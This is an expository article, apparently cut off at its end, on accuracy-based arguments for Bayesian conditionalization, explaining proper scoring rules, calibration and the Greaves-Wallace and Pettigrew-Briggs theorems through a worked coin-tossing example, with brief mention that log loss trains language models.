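# Accuracy-based arguments for update rules and the losses used to train AI systems

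## What are credences, update rules and scoring rules?

Accuracy-based arguments for update rules belong to formal epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies rational belief with mathematical tools. Philosophers who give these arguments start from the premise that it is better to be confident of what is true and doubtful of what is false, and they try to derive from it how a person should revise her opinions when she learns something new. Most of them defend conditionalization, the standard rule of Bayesian reasoning. Engineers train many machine-learning systems with the same functions that philosophers use to measure closeness to the truth, which raises the question of whether this training leads a system to revise its predictions as the philosophers recommend.

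### Credences and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for certainty that a proposition is true and 0 for certainty that it is false. Imagine a woman with a coin that is one of two kinds. Coins of kind A land heads 80 percent of the time, coins of kind B 40 percent. They look alike, and she has a credence of 0.5 in each. She is about to toss the coin once, and her credences in the four ways things might turn out are these:

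| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Coin B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

These numbers satisfy the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states them simply for a finite list of possibilities: no credence is negative, the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Her credence in heads must therefore be 0.6. Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey these axioms, and it is traditionally defended by appeal to betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false, so she loses $5 whatever happens. Some philosophers wanted a reason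 that had less to do with money, and turned to accuracy.

The conditional credence in H given E is the credence in H and E together, divided by the credence in E (which must be above zero). For the woman with the coin, the credence in A given heads is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and the credence in A given tails is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. A person conditionalizes if, on learning E and nothing more, they set their new credence in each H to their old credence in H given E. The woman's credence in A would then move from 0.5 to 2/3 if she sees heads, or to 1/4 if she sees tails.

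She can also apply the rule directly to the table. When she sees heads, she crosses out the tails column and divides the remaining credences by 0.6 so that they again add up to 1. This preserves their ratios, so she still thinks "A and heads" twice as likely as "B and heads", as she did before the toss. That seems right, because heads is true in both possibilities and so cannot by itself favour either. The rule does not supply her starting credence of 0.5 in A. If she had started at 0.9, her credence after seeing heads would have been about 0.95, and Bayesians disagree about how far rationality constrains such starting points.

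Heads and tails form an evidence partition, a set of possible pieces of evidence of which exactly one is true, and she will learn which. An update plan is a rule, fixed beforehand, that assigns a set of new credences to each thing she might learn. The conditionalizing plan is "2/3 in A after heads, 1/4 after tails", but "stay at 0.5 whatever happens" and "0.9 after heads, 0.1 after tails" are also update plans. The original accuracy arguments concern update plans, and their main theorem is that the conditionalizing plan has the lowest expected loss, calculated with the credences she holds before the toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) points out that a norm about which plan to have is weaker than a norm about what to do once the coin has landed.

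### Scoring a credence

We can measure a credence's accuracy by treating it as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for truth and 0 for falsehood. A scoring rule is a function that takes a credence or forecast, and what turns out to be true, and returns a score. Here the score is always a loss, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that both sign conventions are in use. Many philosophers write about "epistemic utility", which is the loss with its sign reversed.

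The Brier score is the squared gap between the credence and the truth. After heads, the woman has a credence of 2/3 in A, so her loss is (1 − 2/3)² = 1/9 if the coin is A and (2/3)² = 4/9 if it is B. With several possibilities, one adds up the squared gaps, which only doubles the score for a yes-or-no question. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true possibility. Hers is −ln(2/3), about 0.41, if the coin is A, and −ln(1/3), about 1.10, if it is B. The two rules differ on confident mistakes. Someone who gives zero credence to a truth has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite log loss.

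The study of scoring rules began in weather forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and in 1956 McCarthy was the first to state clearly the general condition that both rules meet. Log loss, known in machine learning as cross-entropy, is also the standard training loss for language models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives it as the objective for both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, where the model's task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

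McCarthy's condition is now called propriety. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected loss, by the lights of any probability function, is lowest for that function alone. For a single proposition this takes one line to check. Let a person's credence be p, and let her work out the loss she should expect from holding or announcing some number x. For the Brier score it is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², with derivative 2(x − p).

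The derivative is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above it, so the expected loss is lowest only at x = p. The expected log loss is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x). Its derivative, (x − p)/(x(1 − x)), is also negative below p and positive above it, so the expected log loss is also lowest only at x = p.

The plain gap between credence and truth, without the square, looks like the most natural measure of all. It fails. Its expected value is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, and the derivative, 1 − 2p, does not contain x, so the expected loss runs in a straight line and the lowest point lies at one end. With a credence of 0.7 that end is 1. The expected losses, all by the lights of someone whose credence is 0.7, come out as follows:

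| Number stated | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives a worse case. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone will draw one at random. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person with a credence of 0 in each colour has a total of only 1, even though her credences are absurd, since she knows that one of the colours will be drawn. The Brier score ranks the two sensibly, with 2/3 for the first person and 1 for the second.

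Zero–one loss lies between these cases. It counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of one half. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper. For someone with a credence of 0.7, forecasting 0.7 minimizes expected loss, but so does forecasting 0.6 or 0.99.

### Why insist on strict propriety?

Someone who is 70 percent confident of rain and measures accuracy by absolute error will expect certainty of rain to be more accurate than her own credence. If she cares about accuracy, her opinion therefore gives her a reason to abandon it, even though she has learned nothing new about the weather. Levinstein compares her to the speaker in Moore's paradox, who says that it is raining but that she does not believe it. The opposite condition is called immodesty, which means that a rational person expects her own credences to be more accurate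 than any alternative she might adopt on the same evidence.

Immodesty alone does not quite deliver strict propriety, as *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (Pérez Carballo 2023) notes. Someone already certain of rain can use absolute error and still be immodest, because at a credence of 1 that measure also favours keeping the credence one has. The argument also needs the premise that any credences obeying the probability axioms could be the rational ones to have, so that no measure of accuracy may rule them out in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* traces a defence of this premise to the philosopher James Joyce. If all one knows about an event is that its objective chance is 0.7, then 0.7 is the only reasonable credence to have in it, and the same holds for any other chance. Alan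 Hájek objected that propositions about the chances themselves may not have chances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one might extend his argument to propositions of ethics and mathematics. The objection matters little for beliefs about coins and weather, but more for anyone who wants a single measure of accuracy for every kind of belief.

The claim that every alternative looks worse is also stronger than the claim that no alternative looks better. In *Strict Propriety is Weak*, Campbell-Moore and Levinstein concede that the usual argument supports only the weaker claim, but show that the stronger one follows from it if losses add up across propositions and moving a credence closer to the truth always lowers the loss. Zero–one loss fails the second condition, because raising one's credence in a true proposition from 0.7 to 0.9 does not change the loss.

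It is unclear whether scoring rules really measure accuracy. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) recalls Patrick Maher and Allan Gibbard's complaint that the value these scores measure goes well beyond closeness to the truth, and she develops a rival account on which credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses. Levinstein also doubts that one could arrive at strict propriety by reflecting on the notion of inaccuracy alone. His own answer is the practical one that people act on their credences, often before they know which decisions they will face, and a scoring rule can sum up how much they are likely to lose by relying on a given credence.

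In one of his examples, a ticket pays $2 if a certain proposition is true, and its price is a random amount between $0 and $2. In the coin case, the proposition is that the coin is A, and the woman has credence 2/3 in it after seeing heads. The ticket is worth $1.33 to her, so she buys it at any lower price. If the coin is A, she goes wrong only when the price is between $1.33 and $2. This happens a third of the time, and she then misses a profit of 1/3 of a dollar on average, so her average loss is 1/9 of a dollar. If the coin is B, she goes wrong whenever she buys. This happens two thirds of the time, at an average price of 2/3 of a dollar, so her average loss is 4/9 of a dollar. These average losses equal her Brier scores in the two cases.

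Mark Schervish published the general theorem in 1989. In many decisions, a person should act if her credence is above some threshold q and refrain if it is below. Let m(q) be the weight she gives to decisions with threshold q, which combines how likely she is to face them and how much is at stake. If the proposition is true, a credence of x gives her a loss of (1 − q)m(q) at every threshold q from x up to 1, where she wrongly refrains. If it is false, she has a loss of q·m(q) at every threshold from 0 up to x, where she wrongly acts. Adding up these losses always gives a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if m is positive almost everywhere, that is, if she rules out no range of decisions in advance. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper rule arises in this way.

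A constant weight gives the Brier score. The weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, gives log loss. Levinstein uses the example of fire insurance. A homeowner whose credence that her house will burn down is 0.01 needs a very different policy from one whose credence is 0.0001, so she has reason to use a score roughly like log loss for credences near zero. The match is only rough because the difference between one in a million and one in ten million will not change what she buys.

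This reading explains why strictly proper rules are special without appealing to a purely intellectual value, and why there are so many of them. But Levinstein assumes from the start that the person's credences obey the probability axioms and that she maximizes expected utility, so the theorem cannot independently support those assumptions. He also assumes that neither her credence nor her action affects whether the proposition is true.

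### Accuracy and calibration

People often praise forecasters for being calibrated, which is different from being accurate. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability she states. We can score a single forecast for accuracy, but we need a whole record of forecasts to judge calibration.

Suppose someone repeats the coin experiment many times, picking kind A or B at random for each toss. One forecaster can't tell the coins apart and always announces a 60 percent chance of heads. She is calibrated, because 60 percent of the tosses land heads. Another forecaster can read a label on the coin, and he announces 80 percent for A and 40 percent for B. He is also calibrated, but because he knows more, his average Brier score is better, at 0.20 compared with her 0.24.

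Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give a starker version, in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. Announcing 50 percent every day is calibrated over any even number of days and has a Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days has a score of 0. They write the Brier score as the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared distance between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement part measures how mixed rainy and dry days are among the days that received the same forecast. A forecaster who says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly, so her refinement part is 0. Each forecast is 25 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on its days, so her calibration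 part is 1/16. Her Brier score is therefore 1/16, a quarter of the score of the perfectly calibrated 50 percent forecaster.

Calibration is also easy to achieve. Foster and Hart recall a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who may randomize can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does and without knowing any meteorology. Calibration is still useful. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, shows that suitably calibrated forecasts let people work out in advance how well a policy, such as taking an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25 percent, will serve them overall. But a constant forecast at the base rate is calibrated too, and more refined forecasts let people fit their decisions to what they each stand to gain or lose. A gambler who needs at least a 70 percent chance of heads before she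 will bet never bets if she listens to the forecaster who always says 60, but she bets on every A coin if she listens to the one who reads the labels.

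## Why does conditionalizing maximize expected accuracy?

The forecaster who could read the label did better because he knew more. The woman with the coin has no label to read, but she will see a toss, and she can work out beforehand how much each update plan would help her. We can measure her loss by the Brier score of her credence, after the toss, that the coin is A. The table shows her loss in each of the four possibilities, with her present credence in that possibility at the top of the column. Her expected loss is the average of these four losses, weighted by those credences.

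| Plan for the credence in A | A, heads (0.4) | B, heads (0.2) | A, tails (0.1) | B, tails (0.3) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 after heads, 1/4 after tails | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 after heads, 0.1 after tails | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

If she conditionalizes, the toss lowers her expected loss from 0.25 to 0.208. If she plans to jump to 0.9 or 0.1 instead, her expected loss stays at 0.25, the same as if she had never looked at the coin. These losses can also be measured in money, using Levinstein's ticket, which has a random price and pays $2 if the coin is A. When she buys after the toss, she expects to lose 20.8 cents if she conditionalizes and 25 cents if she jumps to 0.9 or 0.1 or ignores the toss.

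Her credence that the overreacting plan would make her more accurate is 0.7, because the plan has the lower loss if the coin is A and lands heads or if it is B and lands tails. But it would reduce her loss by at most 0.10 in those two cases and increase it by 0.25 or 0.37 in the other two.

Under the Brier score, a plan's expected inaccuracy, by her own credences, exceeds that of conditionalizing by the squared gap between the planned credence and the conditional credence, averaged over the evidence. The overreacting plan is 0.233 too high after heads and 0.15 too low after tails, so its excess is 0.6 × 0.233² + 0.4 × 0.15², or about 0.042. The excess for staying at 0.5 is 0.6 × 0.167² + 0.4 × 0.25², which is also about 0.042. The two happen to be equal in this example, but neither could be negative, because squares are never negative.

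### The theorem

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, the philosophers Greaves and Wallace (2006) asked whether conditionalizing can be expected to serve the aims of inquiry, a question earlier defences of the rule had not directly addressed. They proved a general theorem. Suppose a person's credences obey the probability axioms, she will learn which member of an evidence partition is true, and a strictly proper scoring rule measures her loss. Then conditionalizing has a lower expected loss, calculated with her present credences, than any plan that departs from it on evidence to which she gives nonzero credence.

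*Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (Schoenfield 2017) divides the assumption about evidence into two parts: the things the person might learn form a partition, and whatever she learns is true. Greaves and Wallace state only the first part explicitly, but their proof relies on both. Together they mean that the woman is certain she will learn "heads" if and only if the coin lands heads. The theorem does not cover evidence that might mislead her or that she might fail to notice.

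Greaves and Wallace also require that a plan assign the same credences whenever the person learns the same thing, a condition they call availability. Without it, the best plan would be to become certain of A if the coin is A and certain of B if it is B, which would give a loss of zero. The woman cannot follow this plan, because heads looks the same whichever coin she tossed.

The calculation also takes for granted that her choice of plan has no effect on which coin she holds or how it lands.

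### The proof

The proof is short, and the coin shows how it goes. Let x be the credence in A that a plan assigns after heads, and y the credence it assigns after tails. Write L(x, A) for the loss of x if the coin is A, and L(x, B) for its loss if the coin is B. The expected loss of the plan is then

0.4 L(x, A) + 0.2 L(x, B) + 0.1 L(y, A) + 0.3 L(y, B).

The first two terms belong to heads and the last two to tails. Because the evidence forms a partition, every possibility falls into exactly one such group. Because of availability, the same x appears throughout the heads group and the same y throughout the tails group. Now divide each group by the credence in its evidence and put that credence in front:

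0.6 [2/3 L(x, A) + 1/3 L(x, B)] + 0.4 [1/4 L(y, A) + 3/4 L(y, B)].

The numbers inside the first bracket are her conditional credences given heads, so the bracket is the expected loss of x for someone whose credence in A is 2/3. By strict propriety, it is lowest only when x is 2/3. Similarly, the second bracket is lowest only when y is 1/4. She can choose x and y separately, so the plan that minimizes both brackets minimizes the total.

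The general proof replaces heads and tails with any finite evidence partition. Let c be the prior credences, meaning those held before the evidence arrives, and let a(E) be the set of credences that the plan assigns after E. Then

expected loss = Σ c(E) × [Σ c(s | E) L(a(E), s)],

where the outer sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence and the inner one over the possibilities s in which E is true. Since the conditional credences given E obey the probability axioms themselves, strict propriety applies to each inner sum.

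Conditionalizing also does best under log loss instead of squared error. The woman's expected log loss is 0.61 if she conditionalizes, 0.69 if she ignores the toss and 0.76 if she overreacts. Conditionalizing is best under every strictly proper score, but the order of the other plans can vary. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does, so under log loss overreacting is worse than ignoring the toss.

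Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, compares Greaves and Wallace's proof with an older one by Peter Brown, from 1976, and the two are almost identical line by line. Brown supposed that a person will choose among some actions after the evidence comes in, and he valued her plan for updating by the utility of the action she would then choose. For any set of actions, conditionalizing has at least as high an expected utility as any other plan. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, add that for every rival plan there is some set of actions with which conditionalizing does strictly better. Schervish's theorem shows that a strictly proper score can be read as a sum of losses over many possible decisions. On that reading, Greaves and Wallace's theorem can be seen as Brown's result for a person who does not yet know which decision she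 will face.

### Scores that are not strictly proper

The proof uses strict propriety only in its last step. Greaves and Wallace prove their main result, that the best plan is to quasi-conditionalize, without assuming it. On learning E, a person who quasi-conditionalizes works out her conditional credences given E, then adopts whichever credences have the lowest expected loss, calculated using those conditional credences. If the score is strictly proper, the credences she adopts are the conditional credences themselves, so ordinary conditionalization follows as a corollary.

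With other scores, conditionalizing and quasi-conditionalizing can give different credences. Suppose the woman measures her loss by absolute error. After heads, her conditional credence in A is 2/3, and the credence with the lowest expected error, calculated from 2/3, is 1. After tails, her conditional credence is 1/4, and the credence with the lowest expected error is 0. Quasi-conditionalizing therefore makes her certain after a single toss. Her expected error is 0.30 if she quasi-conditionalizes, 0.42 if she conditionalizes, and 0.50 if she ignores the toss. If the first toss landed heads and she conditionalized on later tosses, she would remain certain that the coin was A however many landed tails, because conditionalizing leaves a credence of 1 unchanged.

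Under zero–one loss, however, conditionalizing ties with the plan of jumping to 0.9 or 0.1. Both have an expected loss of 0.30 because they put her credence on the same side of one half whatever she learns. Anyone who wants the theorem to single out conditionalization must therefore defend strict propriety, and doubts about whether strictly proper scores measure accuracy also apply to the theorem.

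The same division by evidence works for plain beliefs, which a person either has or lacks. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, let a true belief have value R, a false belief −W, and suspending judgment 0. Believing a proposition then has a higher expected value than suspending judgment when one's credence in it exceeds W/(R + W). With R = 2 and W = 3, that threshold is 0.6. Before the toss, the woman should suspend judgment about which coin it is. She should plan to believe it is A if it lands heads, since her credence in A would then be 2/3, and B if it lands tails, since her credence in B would then be 3/4. Rooyakkers (2025) proves that the plan with the highest expected value is to believe exactly those propositions whose conditional credence is high enough, a result he calls a Qualitative Greaves-Wallace Theorem.

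### Why should her own prior decide?

Which plan has the lowest expected loss depends on the prior used to calculate it. A friend might agree with the woman about how often each kind of coin lands heads but start with a credence of 0.9 that this one is A. By his calculation, her conditionalizing plan has an expected loss of 0.203. The overreacting plan does better, at 0.186, mainly because it would make her very confident of A after heads, and he expects heads. Conditionalizing on his own prior does best, at 0.083. The theorem therefore implies that each person should plan to conditionalize on their own prior, even if it is absurd.

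Pettigrew and Briggs ask what gives a person's prior this authority. One answer is that it is the prior her evidence supports, but then the theorem applies only to people whose priors are uniquely well supported. Another answer is that the prior is her own, and that choosing a plan she expects to do worse is irrational in the same way as choosing any other option she expects to do worse. That seems right, but it makes failing to conditionalize no more than a bad bet. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may be foolish, but she does not contradict herself, and she might win. Several philosophers had made the stronger claim that someone who does not conditionalize is inconsistent.

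Some decision theorists also reject the rule that one should maximize expected value. They point to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people take a sure gain in one choice and a gamble in the other, though no assignment of utilities to the outcomes can explain both preferences. These theorists defend rules that give extra weight to risk. Someone who follows such a rule might reasonably decline to rank plans by expected loss alone.

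### The argument from dominance

Pettigrew and Briggs therefore look for an argument that doesn't use expectations. They model it on an argument for the probability axioms. The person who was sure to lose $5 on her two tickets had credences of 0.75 and 0.30. If these are her credences that it will rain and that it won't, lowering each by 0.025, to 0.725 and 0.275, would reduce her total Brier score from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if it rains, and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if it doesn't. The second pair strongly dominates the first, which means that its loss is lower in every possible world. One option weakly dominates another if its loss is never higher and is lower in at least one world. In 2009 Predd and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of strictly proper scores, every set of credences that violates the axioms is strongly dominated by some probability function, and that nothing even weakly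 dominates a probability function.

Dominance does not rule out the overreacting plan if we score the prior and the plan separately. The woman's prior obeys the axioms, so nothing dominates it. Nothing dominates the plan either, because it is the conditionalizing plan for some other prior. Someone who thought "A and heads" nine times as likely as "B and heads", and "B and tails" nine times as likely as "A and tails", should adopt exactly that plan. The fault must lie in combining her prior with this plan, so Pettigrew and Briggs score the two together.

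They make these assumptions about the loss:

- It adds up across propositions.
- It varies continuously with each credence.
- For each proposition, it depends only on the credence and on whether the proposition is true.
- It is strictly proper.
- The total loss of a prior and a plan in a given world is the loss of the prior plus the loss of the credences that the plan assigns to the evidence in that world.

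The possible pieces of evidence still form a partition. Under these conditions, if a plan does not conditionalize on its prior, then some other pair of prior and plan, in which the plan does conditionalize on the prior, has a lower total loss in every possible world.

A simplified version of the coin case illustrates this. Suppose the woman plans to respond correctly to tails but to jump to a credence of 0.9 in A after heads. We score her prior on the three possibilities "A and heads", "B and heads" and "tails", where her credences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and then her later credence in A. The rival pair has prior credences of 0.45, 0.13 and 0.42 in the same possibilities. Its credence in A after heads is 0.45/0.58, or about 0.776, as conditionalizing on that prior requires. Both pairs have the same plan for tails, so the table omits that plan's loss.

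| Loss | A and heads | B and heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her prior | 0.560 | 0.960 | 0.560 |
| Her credence after heads | 0.010 | 0.810 | none |
| **Her total** | **0.570** | **1.770** | **0.560** |
| Rival prior | 0.496 | 1.136 | 0.556 |
| Rival credence after heads | 0.050 | 0.602 | none |
| **Rival total** | **0.546** | **1.738** | **0.556** |

The rival pair has a lower total loss in every column. If the woman had kept her prior and corrected only her plan, to 2/3 after heads, the new pair would not have dominated the old one, because her loss would have risen in the case where the coin is A and lands heads.

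### How the dominance proof works

The proof is geometric. We write the woman's pair as a single point with four coordinates, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9), where the last is her planned credence in A after heads. Each world has an ideal point, with truth values in place of her credences. If the coin is A and lands heads, it is (1, 0, 0, 1), and if the coin is B and lands heads, it is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the coin lands tails, she never uses the plan for heads, so we leave the last coordinate at 0.9 and the ideal point is (0, 0, 1, 0.9). Her total Brier loss in each world, shown in the table, is the squared distance from her point to that world's ideal point.

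Pettigrew and Briggs prove that, when the credences obey the probability axioms, a plan conditionalizes on its prior exactly when the point for the pair is an average of its ideal points, weighted by the prior credences. In the woman's case, the last coordinate of the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.76, which differs from her planned 0.9. If she had planned on 2/3, it would have been 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 2/3, which matches her plan.

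Her point therefore lies outside the triangle whose corners are the three ideal points. The nearest point in the triangle is closer to all three corners than hers is, by the same reasoning as in Pythagoras's theorem. That point represents a pair with a lower loss in every world. The same result holds for other scores that meet the conditions, each with its own measure of distance.

That nearest pair need not conditionalize, however. In this example, its prior is about 0.432, 0.145 and 0.423 and its planned credence is 0.813, whereas conditionalizing the new prior would give 0.749. Pettigrew and Briggs finish by repeating the step, infinitely often if necessary, using a technique from set theory called transfinite induction. In *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, Nielsen (2021) offers a simpler proof that stops after one step. He claims that the nearest pair already conditionalizes,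 but the numbers above are a counterexample.

We can still avoid the infinite repetition. We compare every pair with the nearest pair, world by world, and choose one whose largest increase in loss is as small as possible, counting a decrease as a negative increase. Such a pair exists because there are finitely many worlds and the loss varies continuously. Its loss is no higher than the nearest pair's in any world, so it also dominates the original. It must conditionalize, because otherwise some further pair would have a lower loss in every world, and hence a smaller largest increase, which contradicts the choice.

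### Evidence with zero credence

Nielsen also found a mistake in the original theorem, and his correction stands. Pettigrew and Briggs had claimed that nothing even weakly dominates a pair that conditionalizes and obeys the probability axioms. Nielsen imagines someone who gives no credence to the first of three possibilities and 1/2 to each of the other two. She will learn whether the first is true. If it is, she plans to become certain of the second, which she will just have learned is false. This absurd plan counts as conditionalizing, since the rule doesn't constrain how she responds to evidence she gave zero credence. If she planned instead to become certain of the first possibility, her later Brier loss over all the propositions would fall from 4 to 0 in the world where that possibility is true and stay the same in the others.

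The mistake matters because Pettigrew and Briggs's norm forbids a pair only if another pair strongly dominates it and nothing even weakly dominates that other pair. Without the second condition, a person whose every option is dominated by another could never satisfy the norm. Because some conditionalizing pairs are weakly dominated, it is unclear whether the norm forbids failing to conditionalize.

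Nielsen repairs the argument by adding what he calls the Blackwell condition, which requires a person's plan to give credence 1 to whatever she learns, even if her prior credence in it was 0. He proves that nothing weakly dominates a conditionalizing pair that obeys the probability axioms and meets this condition, and that some pair weakly dominates any conditionalizing pair that violates it. Every pair that fails to conditionalize is then strongly dominated by a pair that nothing dominates, which is what the norm requires.

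Nielsen's version is also more general. For priors that violate the probability axioms, he strengthens the original theorem's weak dominance to strong dominance, so the same norm rules out both these priors and plans that fail to conditionalize. A stricter norm that also forbids pairs weakly dominated by an undominated rival would require everyone to meet the Blackwell condition. Nielsen leaves open whether that norm is defensible. The expected-loss theorem can't settle this, because evidence with zero credence adds nothing to an expected loss.

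### What dominance adds, and what it assumes

The dominance argument does not rely on the woman's expectations. The rival pair is more accurate whichever coin she has and however it lands, and she can see this without deciding how likely each case is. A decision theorist who rejects expected utility can accept the argument, provided the choice of credences does not affect the facts they concern. The argument also applies to someone whose credences violate the probability axioms, a case Greaves and Wallace's theorem does not cover.

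Pettigrew and Briggs's argument resembles an older one about money, David Lewis's diachronic Dutch book. Suppose again that the woman plans to raise her credence that the coin is A to 0.9 after heads. Before the toss, she will sell for 66.7 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is A, with the sale cancelled if the coin lands tails. After heads, she will buy an identical ticket for 90 cents, losing 23.3 cents on the two tickets. Because her credence in heads is 0.6, she will also pay 14 cents before the toss for a bet that returns 23.3 cents on heads. If the coin lands heads, the bet covers her loss on the tickets, but she still loses the 14 cents she paid for it. If it lands tails, she also loses 14 cents. Pettigrew and Briggs see their argument as related to Lewis's in the way Greaves and Wallace's is related to Brown's, with accuracy in place of money.

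The conclusion is weaker in one respect, because the dominance theorem shows only that the woman's prior and plan do not fit together. She could remove the conflict by changing either, whereas the expected-loss theorem shows which plan she should adopt given her prior. If she wants to keep her plan of jumping to 0.9 after heads, she can adopt a prior on which that plan is the conditionalizing one. Philosophers call this a wide-scope requirement because it applies to the prior and the plan together.

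The argument also depends on adding the losses from before and after the toss. In the table, if the coin is A and lands heads, the rival's later credence is less accurate than the woman's, with a loss of 0.050 compared with 0.010. The rival has the lower total loss only because its prior was more accurate. Someone who thinks earlier accuracy cannot make up for later inaccuracy will not judge the woman and the rival by their totals. Pettigrew and Briggs note that the two losses need not count equally, since their theorem holds for any weighted sum with positive weights. They defend adding the losses by arguing that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime. They admit that a sceptic could insist that only accuracy at a given time matters, and say they are not sure how to settle the dispute.

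## Why keep to the plan once the evidence is in?

The expected-loss theorem compares plans before the evidence arrives. Before she tosses the coin, the woman can work out that she should plan to move to a credence of 2/3 in A if it lands heads. Suppose it lands heads and, in the excitement, she ends up at 0.9. If she now asks which credence would be most accurate, she has to use her current credences to answer. Calculated with those, the expected Brier score is 0.09 for a credence of 0.9 and 0.144 for 2/3, so she expects that going back to the plan would make her less accurate.

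She would have approved of her new credence wherever she ended up. If the heads had somehow moved her down to 0.1, she would expect a score of 0.09 from staying there and a worse score, 0.411, from moving to 2/3. Strict propriety guarantees that she will expect her own credences to score best, however she came to have them, as long as they are coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms. Approving of her credences after an update therefore doesn't justify the update, because even the worst updates pass this test if they leave her coherent.

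The missing premise is that a person who must plan to respond to some evidence in a certain way must also respond that way when the evidence comes. Topey calls this Follow-Through in *Best Laid Plans* and credits the point to Pettigrew. The premise is less obvious than it sounds, because on seeing heads the woman learns something her earlier credences left out, and she may wonder why she should still be guided by their estimates of accuracy. The dominance argument needs the premise too, since it compares pairs of a prior and a plan, and after the toss she can no longer change her prior.

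The premise also cannot cover every plan that looks good in advance, because it would then require people to believe every truth and no falsehood. *Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina 2023) considers limiting the requirement to plans whose condition the person has learned. On learning E, a person must carry out the plan that was best for the case where E is true. The woman has learned "heads", so she must do what was best for heads. The plan to be certain of A if the coin is A does not bind her, even if the coin is A, because she has not learned that it is.

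### Old credences over the worlds that remain

After the toss, the woman could consult her new credences, which approve of themselves, or her old ones. Her old credences, taken whole, are no help either. They put A at 0.5, so by their lights the most accurate credence is 0.5. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, propose that she use the old credences but count only the worlds that are still possible. Two such worlds remain after heads, "A and heads" with an old credence of 0.4 and "B and heads" with 0.2. She should choose the x that minimizes

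0.4(1 − x)² + 0.2x², with derivative 1.2x − 0.8,

and the minimum is at x = 2/3. The weights add up to only 0.6, but this doesn't matter, since multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the lowest point where it is. Leitgeb and Pettigrew prove in general that minimizing this sum for each proposition is equivalent to conditionalizing, provided the old credence in the evidence was above zero.

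Their proof uses quadratic scores like Brier's, which they had defended in a companion article. The coin example would give 2/3 under any strictly proper score, because the sum is the heads group from Greaves and Wallace's proof. The mathematics is therefore hardly new, but they use it to support a new norm, which applies after the evidence has arrived and does not refer to plans.

To explain why she should use the old credences in this way, Campbell-Moore and Salow offer a picture in which seeing heads first eliminates the tails worlds, without any reasoning on her part, and leaves everything else unchanged. She then has to decide what to believe using the credences that are left. They grant that nobody passes through such a stage, but think it may be a fair reconstruction of how a deliberate update would go. However, the picture stipulates that the surviving credences keep their ratios,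 which is just what conditionalizing requires. A person who doubts that "A and heads" should remain twice as likely as "B and heads" will not accept the norm.

Some philosophers also see no reason for a person to defer to her own earlier evaluations more than to those of an equally rational and well-informed stranger. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, gives a reason to let earlier beliefs have some influence on later ones. He considers people whose evidence comes to reveal less about their position in the world than it once did. If they drop the beliefs that only the earlier evidence supported, they foreseeably become less accurate.

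### Narrower targets

Another reply is to make the arguments less ambitious. Horowitz holds in *Shrinking Three Arguments for Conditionalization* (2021) that Lewis's Dutch book, Greaves and Wallace's argument and the dominance argument all improve if they focus more narrowly on what is wrong with an update that does not conditionalize. In the coin case, the argument could consider only heads. By the woman's own conditional credences given heads, a credence of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.277, which is worse than the 0.222 for 2/3. This counts against the jump to 0.9, whatever she would have done after tails.

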